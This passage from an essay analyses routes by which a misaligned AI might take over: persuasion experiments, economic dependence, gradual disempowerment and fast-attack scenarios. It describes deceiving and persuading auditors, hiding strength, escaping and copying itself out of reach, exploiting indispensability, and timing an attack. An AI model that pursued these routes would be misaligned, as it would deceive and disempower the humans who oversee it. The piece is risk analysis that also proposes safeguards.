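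A misaligned AI may not share human societies' unwillingness to take casualties. Guerrillas try to make the stronger side tired of losing people, and Mack's theory depends on a public that can force its leaders to stop. A misaligned AI has no voters. It would probably treat a wrecked drone as a loss of metal and factory time, and it would not have to provide decades of medical care afterward, as a government does for wounded soldiers. A long war could still hurt it by using up resources and giving its opponents time to improve, but it would be less likely than a democracy to give up a war it was winning.

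Guerrillas have often sheltered across a friendly border or taken supplies from a rival great power, but Arreguín-Toft found that this support did not explain their success. Even without it, weak sides were three times as likely to win when the two sides' approaches differed as when they matched. However, a worldwide takeover would leave no friendly country to retreat to.

Unlike the weaker side in nearly all of these wars, humans could attack their opponent's home territory. Iraq could not bomb the factories that made American tanks, and the Aztecs could not land an army in Spain. An AI's data centres and power supplies would be inside the country it was trying to conquer, and human staff would control access to many of them. The humans could also have nuclear weapons, which neither the Iraqis nor the North Vietnamese had.

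## Could an AI gain control by persuading people?

An AI that persuaded enough people, or the right few, to hand over power would not have to destroy anything. It would keep its human workers and trading partners, and people who wanted it in charge would have no reason to attack its data centres. Talking to many people would also take little effort, because one chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once. The main remaining risk would be defeat, since people who saw through the plan might switch the AI off. The AI's expected losses therefore depend mostly on how likely the persuasion is to work.

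The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that the classic case for fearing AI relies heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different methods. When Barnett brought up the costs of takeover in the comments, a commenter replied that people should worry about more than violent or unlawful takeovers. The commenter suggested that AIs might invent an ideology with the combined pull of communism and Christianity, until people worshipped the AIs and willingly starved so that the robot economy could grow. The commenter called this an extreme example but thought many milder ones were also worth fearing.

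History offers some support for this fear. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI and persuasion, observes that ideas can be especially powerful when they entrench the power of the people who came up with them. But it warns against overestimating how well anyone can control an idea's spread or effects. If an AI founded a religion, for example, the believers might disagree with the AI about what the religion required.

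### Would it count as a takeover?

Barnett answered that it is very hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda in speculative futures. He considered the ideology example an extreme possibility and expected most realistic cases to fall in between, with a lot of moral ambiguity. He preferred to specify which kind of takeover worried him most, and his own argument was about violent and unlawful takeovers.

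A takeover gives AI systems power against human wishes, so whether gaining power by persuasion is a takeover depends on which wishes count. People the AI has persuaded no longer object to what it is doing, but they might have objected strongly before it started talking to them. One reasonable test is whether people would still agree if they knew what the AI wanted and how it had chosen what to tell them. The starving worshippers presumably would not. It is harder to judge an AI that runs a tax office better than any human, argues truthfully that it should run the treasury too, and eventually runs the whole government.

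Disempowerment is easier to recognise because it depends on whether humans can still reverse their decision. Voters who choose a bad government can usually remove it at the next election. If they give power to an AI and can never take it back, they have lost the ability to shape their future, even if every step was lawful and popular.

Persuasion matters for Barnett's argument because arguing for your own interests is a normal part of life under law. An AI that gained control by persuading people would avoid the costs of war, so those costs would not deter it.

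Carlsmith's essay suggests that an AI's training could be another obstacle. An AI with many routes to power can avoid any method its training has taught it to reject. But if its only route involved lying to humans, even fairly crude training against deception might stop it. Such training would be less of a safeguard if the AI could persuade people without lying.

### What makes an AI persuasive?

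The largest experiments on this are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults took part. Each chatted with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one side of a political issue, and rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The average chat lasted nine minutes. After talking to one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, people's ratings were nearly 12 points higher than the control group's. (This means that an average rating might rise from 40 to 52, not that 12 per cent of people changed sides.)

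Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Among models that AI companies had refined in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Refinement could matter more than size, since two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen or more possible replies, which raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9.

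Tailoring arguments to the individual helped little. Giving the AI information such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their current view added 0.4 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The main evidence that tailoring helps comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, an experiment in which the model used personal data about the people it debated.

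Telling the AI to use lots of facts and evidence worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, ahead of storytelling, moral appeals and a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, it made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive and OpenAI's models considerably less persuasive.

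A fact-checking AI judged 81 per cent of the claims in the British experiments to be accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The share of accurate claims from the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to focus on providing information. Still, the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive.

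An AI might therefore persuade people quite well by choosing true facts that favour its side. Training it not to lie would not prevent this, and Barnett finds it hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda in such cases.

People can also be persuaded during elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. The conversations moved voters' preferences more than television-style advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The chatbots made inaccurate claims even though the researchers had told them to be truthful, and these inaccuracies were unevenly spread.

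### How does AI compare with human persuaders?

A takeover by persuasion would presumably require an AI to argue better than the humans who opposed it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against human persuaders who included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Both sides argued by text with members of the public, who were not told whether their partner was human.

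| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
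| AI | None | About 13 |

No individual human did better than the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48 per cent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

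The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote messages of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI had been winning mainly by making more points, with no sign of special insight into human weaknesses. It might lose much of its advantage in a meeting, where it would have to speak slowly enough for people to follow, though the experiments did not test speech.

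AI can also mislead people more successfully than humans do. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. People chose the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 35 per cent of the time when a paid human did.

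But Claude's lead over the humans, about 13 points at the start of the quiz, shrank by roughly a point with each question, mainly because people grew more resistant to its wrong answers. After people confidently saw through one of its attempts to mislead them, they went along with it 61 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. There was no such drop when people caught a human misleading them. An AI trying to win power by deception would need to keep people's trust for far longer than a ten-question quiz.

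### Can persuasion produce lasting obedience?

A shift of 13 points on one issue is a large effect for a short conversation, but persuading people to submit to an AI's control would take far more. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about policies on which many had no strong view, not about giving up the right to vote or accepting a ruler they could never remove.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, about two fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked with the debaters, canvassers and AIs five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. But an AI could keep talking to people, and nobody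 has tested whether years of persuasive conversation would build up a lasting change.

The closest thing to such a test is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version of the chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued with them.

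The open conversation had about ten times as much effect as the eight weeks of hints. The researchers estimate that it would have moved the vote on a basic income proposal by 21 percentage points, and the hints by 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbot rarely had a good opening for a hint, so it raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users in the hints group never saw it do so. Repetition did not seem to help either. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they did not change their minds any more.

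Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company or an AI could push users harder, but that would make the effort easier to detect. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot's persuasion has to appear in what it writes, so outsiders can test for it.

These results are somewhat reassuring about today's chatbots, but they come from an AI that had not been trained to be persuasive and that followed a cautious instruction about one policy. A much more capable AI might create its own opportunities to persuade people, by recommending news stories or by becoming the adviser that someone consults about everything.

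In all of these experiments, the AI also makes its case without anyone arguing against it. An AI seeking power would face opposition from politicians, journalists, priests and probably other AIs. They might be able to make it less persuasive without answering its arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and had less success when they saw it as politically biased. Opponents could easily accuse an AI that asked for control of the government of acting out of self-interest.

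Participants in these experiments had also agreed to take part, usually for pay, so the AI was guaranteed an audience. Most people don't spend much time discussing politics with a chatbot. In one week of September 2026, by Anthropic's count, only about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a summary by Nature Asia, and this could have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

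However, an AI might not need people's devotion, any more than the leaders of an ordinary coup do. Persuading people to stay at home, or to doubt that anything serious is happening, would be much easier than getting them to worship a machine. This kind of persuasion may be the more realistic danger, and the experiments don't measure it.

### Would a few officials be enough?

Even if all of this is true, an AI might not need to persuade millions of people, because a few people control the shutdown procedures of a data centre, the budget of a defence ministry or the command of an army. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues themselves warn that a misaligned AI might use persuasion on the people who audit it.

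Persuasive effects fade, but this is less reassuring when the AI's target is an auditor. A voter has to stay persuaded until election day and a subject population for good, but an auditor only until they approve a new system or decide not to report a warning sign. If the AI can then copy itself somewhere out of reach, it doesn't matter if the auditor has doubts a month later.

The AI might not have to change anyone's mind, either. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation made people about 20 percentage points more likely to sign. The models that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Changes of attitude came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures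 came mainly from people who already did. An AI looking for allies could likewise seek out officials who already distrusted their government or thought that AI should have more power, and talk them into acting on it. (It could also pay them.)

But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, while helping an AI to seize power could mean prison. No experiment comes close to testing whether an AI could persuade someone to do that. Officials also know more about their work than most people know about politics. Among members of the public, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller with those who knew more about the issue, 5.4 points instead of 7.0. This modest difference suggests that ordinary knowledge is only a weak defence, though professionals who have spent years on a subject may be harder to persuade.

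The AI is also less likely to succeed if it needs help from several people. Suppose a plan requires five particular officials, and the AI has an even chance of persuading each one. If their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all five is 1 in 32. It can improve its odds by approaching more people, but each of them might report it. If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report from 20 people is about 64 per cent. Barnett's warning about extra allies applies here too.

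The risk is therefore greatest where one or two people can make an important decision quickly and nobody can reverse it. Requiring several people to approve such decisions, and letting them talk to each other without the AI present, would remove much of the advantage an AI gains by targeting only a few people. Governments and AI companies may not keep such rules as they hand more work to AI.

### Does persuasion keep improving with capability?

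Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general ability have made AI substantially more persuasive. They tested seven leading models on more than 19,000 Americans. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A chat with an AI raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video by a human advocate. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, using an older version of Claude, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

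The link between general capability and persuasiveness is loose, however. Grok 4 scored about twice as well as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but it was the least persuasive model in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Training also matters. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that even small models became significantly more persuasive in simulated settings after training aimed at persuasion. A lab that doesn't train its model to persuade may therefore leave much of the model's persuasive ability undeveloped, and we couldn't tell how much from its general test scores.

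Making models bigger would, on its own, be a very slow way to reach anything like mass conversion. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, raising the average shift from 10 points to 40 would take nearly 19 such increases, and the trend almost certainly won't hold over that range. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions from their experiments would produce a shift of about 16 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

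Gains in persuasion could plausibly slow down because human attention and memory don't grow with the AI's capability. AI now persuades better than humans largely by supplying more information, but even if it could write a thousand claims a second, its influence would still depend on how many a person could read. Picking the most persuasive reply already added much less for leading models, about 0.6 points, than for small open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this could be because leading models produce more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that persuasion has a ceiling.

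The evidence fits a gradual rise in persuasiveness better than a plateau or a sudden jump, but it covers only one kind of persuasion, a short text conversation with a stranger. A far more capable AI could also work out whom to approach and when, arrange for people to hear the same message from sources they trust, and plan over years. None of the experiments measures these skills, and they don't depend on how fast people read. An AI that was very good at them might persuade a few well-chosen people with little risk but still be unable to talk a whole population into giving up power.

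## Could an AI gain control through money and infrastructure?

An AI might gain control without persuading anyone to give up power. People give work to AI systems because it saves time or money, and a company that lets one pay its invoices doesn't think of this as a political decision. If enough companies and governments made choices like this, AI systems could, without a fight, end up running most of what humans depend on.

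The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for AI developers to stop before their systems become too powerful to control. Its essay *Takeover Not Required* describes a future in which humans hand over control of the economy, the power grid and the internet "willingly and enthusiastically".

### From useful to indispensable

An AI could start to gain control by saving a company money. In 2016, Google used an AI to cut the energy it needed for cooling its servers by 40 per cent. Once a company has planned its budget around a saving like that, going back to the old method looks like a loss. The company stops training people to do the job by hand and builds other systems that depend on the AI, so switching it off becomes expensive. If the AI later does something its owners dislike, stopping it may cost them more than putting up with it. At that point, the AI has gained control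 in practice without anyone seizing anything, even though the owners still have the legal right to switch it off.

MIRI uses two imaginary investment firms to explain why people would stop checking an AI's work. Both firms get trading advice from equally good AIs. One has a team that examines every recommendation and asks the AI to explain it, while the other does whatever its AI recommends. If the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day, so the first firm has to drop its checks or lose out.

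This explains why firms would delegate, but not why they would lose control. The second firm still owns its money and could close its account at any time. The example also assumes the AI is already reliable. If it sometimes made ruinous trades, the careful firm might be the one that survived.

MIRI argues that people would lose more by unplugging each new generation of AI. Suppose an AI helps a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100. Removing it would only return the hospital to a standard that everyone recently accepted, but would now mean letting 100 more people die each week. A better AI would save even more lives. The public would judge each removal against the latest standard, so every upgrade would make removal harder to defend.

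Past power cuts show some of the harm that losing a vital system can do. According to MIRI, the 2003 New York blackout lasted 29 hours, affected about 50 million people and may have killed 90. The 2021 Texas grid failure killed about 700. Each cost many billions of dollars. Even a short planned cut can be unacceptable. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered turning off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would waste tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead.

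These costs are small compared with a permanent loss of control. Ninety deaths among 50 million people is fewer than two per million, and most people would accept far worse to prevent a takeover they were sure was coming. The difficulty is that they would not be sure. The cost of unplugging would be immediate and obvious, while experts would still be arguing about the danger. (Shutting down whole networks in an emergency would be harder still.)

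### How much have people handed over?

AI agents have handled very little shopping so far. They made less than 1 per cent of American purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to an Accenture executive quoted in Lichtenberg's *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (2026). She thought the share could reach 10 per cent a year later. Growth has been fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many orders from AI agents as in the previous holiday season, based on the fraud-prevention company's own network of shops.

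AI shopping agents still make a lot of mistakes. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Among adults, 23 per cent trust AI to handle transactions for them. Customers and retailers can also restrict the agents. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new payment service lets customers set spending limits and that Amazon blocks outside agents from its site.

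A shopper can drop an agent at any time, so these purchases give AI little power over anyone. Military use is more serious. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the US military was using AI to help choose targets, plan operations and analyse intelligence. Pentagon staff also widely used Anthropic's coding tool. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, says that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person using AI can now do it in four hours. If he is right, an army that gave up AI would have to find and train planners again or plan far fewer strikes.

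### The Pentagon removes an AI

The Pentagon relied on Anthropic's AI, Claude, but in early 2026 it declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff and contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The first reports supported MIRI's view. Reuters found that some staff were deliberately slow to comply because they thought Claude was better than the alternatives. Other staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. One contractor expected certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The resistance came from users who found Claude useful, and Claude did nothing to cause it.

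But the Pentagon did remove Claude. In September, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said the move was about 90 per cent complete for classified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Sankar said that the military had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to play down the disruption, since Michael was defending the ban and Palantir sells software that lets customers switch between AI models. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. The change nevertheless took about seven months, much less than the contractor had feared.

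The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia. Switching from one AI to another may get easier as AI improves, and MIRI itself points out that AI makes it cheaper to move from old software to new. Doing without AI altogether is probably getting harder, but the Pentagon never had to do that.

If only one company's AI were misaligned, humans could probably replace it at a tolerable cost. They would be in much more trouble if all the leading AIs were misaligned, perhaps because their makers had trained them in similar ways, or if the replacements cooperated with the AI they were replacing. Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, but using several suppliers doesn't protect against a fault they all share.

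### Drift without a plan

Humans could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice also help, but the paper gives more weight to this dependence, which AI could remove.

Firms produce goods for ordinary people because ordinary people have money, which they mostly earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers. If AI did the work instead, workers would earn less, and firms would produce more for whoever had the money. Humans might still get richer while their share of the economy shrank. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid humans for land and energy until humans could no longer afford necessities.

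Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed humans to spread them, so beliefs that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear too. AI systems can now write about, recommend and respond to ideas. If they did most of this, a belief could spread widely even if it was disastrous for humans.

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with states that live off oil and can ignore their people. If machines also did the policing, there would be no officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

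Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of that money lobbying against limits on it.

None of this requires AIs to have a plan, or even to disobey. Every manager and minister could be making a sensible choice, and every AI could be doing what its user asked. The prospect of a destructive war can't prevent this kind of disempowerment, because no AI is choosing between war and peace.

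Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen, but their evidence that it is happening is weaker. They acknowledge that labour's share of American GDP has stayed remarkably stable for over a century, through several waves of automation. They reply with a forecast, which may be right, that AI could eventually do nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones.

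*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises another objection. If AIs earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the humans who own them. If they do earn wages, competition between AIs could push those wages close to the cost of running them. On this view, humans would stay in charge, but a few of them would probably become extremely powerful. Most people might find that nearly as bad as AI control.

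*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that heavy reliance on AI does not disempower humans as long as they have a realistic way to regain their influence. For example, a country that lets AI run its tax office loses control only if nobody remembers how to run the office and no elected government could force a change.

### Using dependence as a lever

A misaligned AI could exploit the same dependence on purpose. AIs can't legally own property, but one could direct the money of somebody who had stopped checking their accounts. It could pay people for small jobs without telling them what the jobs were for, or fund politicians who opposed limits on AI. Lobbying would be especially hard to recognise as an attack because human industries do it all the time. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades shaping government policy and public attitudes.

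An AI that ran a vital service could also threaten to stop it. This would be much riskier, because the threat would reveal that the AI is hostile. Carrying it out could destroy things the AI wanted, and would give even sceptics a reason to unplug the AI despite the disruption.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how such a standoff can go, although Anthropic is a company and wanted limits on the use of its product, not power over the government. Its model was the first the military approved for classified networks, and many users thought it was the best available. The government dropped it anyway, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the courts let the decision stand. Anthropic had rivals ready to take over the work, and an AI with no capable rivals would have had much more leverage.

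A patient AI might therefore make no threats. It could do excellent work and wait as competition pushed firms to give it more work. Investigators would have no plot to discover until the AI used its position, and by then it might be too late.

### Could humans take it back?

Wealth depends on other people agreeing to enforce the owner's claim to it. A court can freeze an account, a regulator can withdraw a licence, and soldiers can seize a data centre. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AIs earned significant wages, humans could easily tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AIs, points out that humans would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. It adds that taxes might discourage work less among AIs than among humans, since AIs may have no interest in leisure.

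Governments might not want to use these powers. *Who needs whom part 2* (2026) notes that states usually compete to attract data centres rather than seize them. Ireland courted Google with a corporate tax rate of 12.5 per cent, and Virginia gave Amazon tax breaks and quick permits. But these examples only show how governments treat data centres that seem safe and profitable. A government would presumably act differently if it believed a data centre was helping to overthrow it.

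A stronger reason to doubt that taxes would be enough is that the more income they cost, the more companies gain by evading them, and countries that adopt them could fall behind those that don't. The same is true of limits on what AI may own. Kulveit and colleagues consider both measures useful stopgaps. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The order does seem to matter, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

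All of these powers depend on who would carry out the order. As long as human police and soldiers can enforce the law, an AI with a lot of money but no force of its own is in a weak position. If AI systems ran most of the weapons, communications and surveillance, a government might need their cooperation to act against them. The Pentagon's use of AI for targeting is a step in that direction, but it is still a long way from that situation because humans command the armed forces.

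Gradual change should also give people time to notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the pressures that speed up disempowerment. Societies reflect on what happens to them, and people organise against changes they dislike. Jedlička thinks major social conflict over AI is likely and could slow or reverse its spread.

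This objection is persuasive for the early stages, when removing an AI is still practical and many people distrust it. Later, the people who know an AI best may fight to keep it, as some did at the Pentagon. A warning also helps only if people agree on what it means. MIRI expects many people to keep saying it is too early to act until acting is no longer practical.

### What would this route cost the AI?

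Like persuasion, this route would spare a misaligned AI nearly all of the destruction cost. But it would take a long time, and the AI's makers might retrain it or replace it with a model with different goals before it finished. Suppose the chance of this is 5 per cent each year. The AI then has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving for ten years and 36 per cent for twenty. A quick attack with a 70 per cent chance of success could look better to it than a peaceful plan that took a decade, even if the attack destroyed some of what it wanted. Waiting would be less risky if its successors were likely to share its goals.

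A more capable AI might not gain control through money and infrastructure much sooner. It would win customers faster, but the pace also depends on how quickly banks, hospitals and armies change their rules, and on whether people trust the AI. Shopping agents already exist, for example, but hardly anyone lets them make purchases.

The AI would be vulnerable throughout that time. Auditors could examine its work, rival AIs could report it, and a single bad mistake could make it lose the trust that the plan relied on. Its wealth would also have value only while humans enforced its contracts and protected its data centres, and it might need human workers too. To be safe if humans withdrew their support, it would need control over weapons as well as money. Trying to get that control would bring back the risk of war, unless governments had handed over the weapons too.

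## Could a fast attack succeed with little damage?

An AI that tried to gain control by getting rich would spend years at risk of being shut down or replaced. A sudden attack might shorten the most dangerous period to days or hours. Many people who fear AI expect this kind of takeover, in which the AI behaves well until it is ready, then acts so fast that humans lose before they can organise a response.

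### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of such an attack in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, describes how an AI might get such a lead and use it. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It soon does most of the improving, and its abilities grow explosively. It then secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and escapes from human control if it needs to. It acts openly only after these preparations.

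Bostrom imagines an AI with several "superpowers", such as hacking or making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that outclassed any single human expert, or even one country's army, could still lack a superpower in this sense.

The closest historical example is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to conquer the world, but Bostrom thinks an AI with a similar lead might have. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his view that many of the constraints that stop humans from exploiting such a lead would not apply to an AI. For example, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, but an AI that cared only about the average result would take the bet if the odds were slightly better than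 even.

The same example shows how hard it is to know whether a lead is decisive. The United States had few bombs in those years, and the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory and army, so an attack might have led to a long and terrible war.

### What speed and surprise would save

Before humans can retaliate, they have to notice the attack, agree on what is happening and give orders. Suppose this takes them six hours, after which they can wreck 2 per cent of the world's data centres every hour until the AI disarms them. An attack that takes 16 hours then costs the AI 20 per cent of the data centres. One that takes eight hours costs 4 per cent, and one that takes five costs nothing. The AI's losses can fall to zero without any change in how much humans are able to destroy. (Speed would not help against orders that humans had given in advance, or against a system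 that retaliated automatically.)

Surprise also has a disadvantage. An AI that hides its strength can't win by making resistance look hopeless, as some coups do, because people don't surrender to an opponent they don't know about.

States also use surprise against each other, sometimes seizing a piece of land before the victim can respond and then daring the victim to start a war. Political scientists call this a *fait accompli*. Dan Altman collected data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a summary of his book *Taking Territory*, states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, but today they more often seize a small region and try to avoid a war.

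A fast seizure doesn't always work. Altman finds that many of the wars since 1945 began when attackers misjudged how the victim would react to a seizure, though this doesn't mean that most seizures lead to war.

These seizures are also a poor model for a takeover of the world. War on the Rocks points out that most of them involved small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. A government that has lost an empty island still has a country to protect, so it may decide that the island isn't worth a war. Humans who were about to lose everything would have no such reason to hold back. An AI would therefore have to make them unable to respond, which is much harder than making them unwilling to. It could instead take power in many small steps, none of them worth fighting over, but it would then give up the advantage of speed.

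### The main takeover scenarios

The best-known arguments for a successful AI attack rest on different assumptions. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs only about as capable as humans could win if there were enough of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more copies.

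The AIs would need somewhere safe to build up their strength, since most of their servers would be in a few places that humans could attack or shut down. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies to rent property and servers, or deceive a company about what its own servers were doing. They would rely on those allies, and on robots and military equipment, to act in the physical world. Most of the AIs would behave well until they saw a real chance of success, just as people who want a revolution usually avoid hopeless uprisings.

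Karnofsky's essay assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and will work together to do it. Given that assumption, he makes a good case that they could win. But he doesn't try to show that they could win with little damage, and parts of his account suggest that they couldn't. He imagines AIs building enough weapons to make humans hesitate to attack them, as many small countries do today. A war between two sides that deter each other could destroy a great deal.

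MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares base their argument on intelligence instead. Their 2025 book argues that humans will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their chapter on a conflict is titled "We'd Lose". The book also tells a story about a superintelligent AI that explores many ways of gaining power before it attacks, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

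Lawfare's review of the book considers its central thesis unproven, partly because it is unclear whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The answer depends largely on how far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources. A good chess program beats every human from an equal start, but a decent club player can beat it if it starts without its queen and both rooks. An AI that starts with no army, land or legal rights would also be at a disadvantage, though humans may give it some of these.

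*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025. In the ending that the group thought more likely, AI becomes superintelligent in late 2027 but does not get rid of humans until 2030, and it never escapes from the company that built it. Eli Lifland, one of the colleagues, explained why in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). The leading companies own most of the chips, so an AI that escaped would fall behind the ones that stayed, and people might notice and unite against it. By staying, it can become the adviser that the company and then the government depend on.

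In 2028 and 2029, humans build robots for the AI, the robots build more factories, and the United States and China set aside zones where this automated economy can operate freely. Lifland puts the point of no return at about the end of 2027. The AI waits another two years to be extremely confident that it can survive without humans, and because it has little to lose by waiting. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a machine that does not age could plan over far longer periods than humans find relevant.

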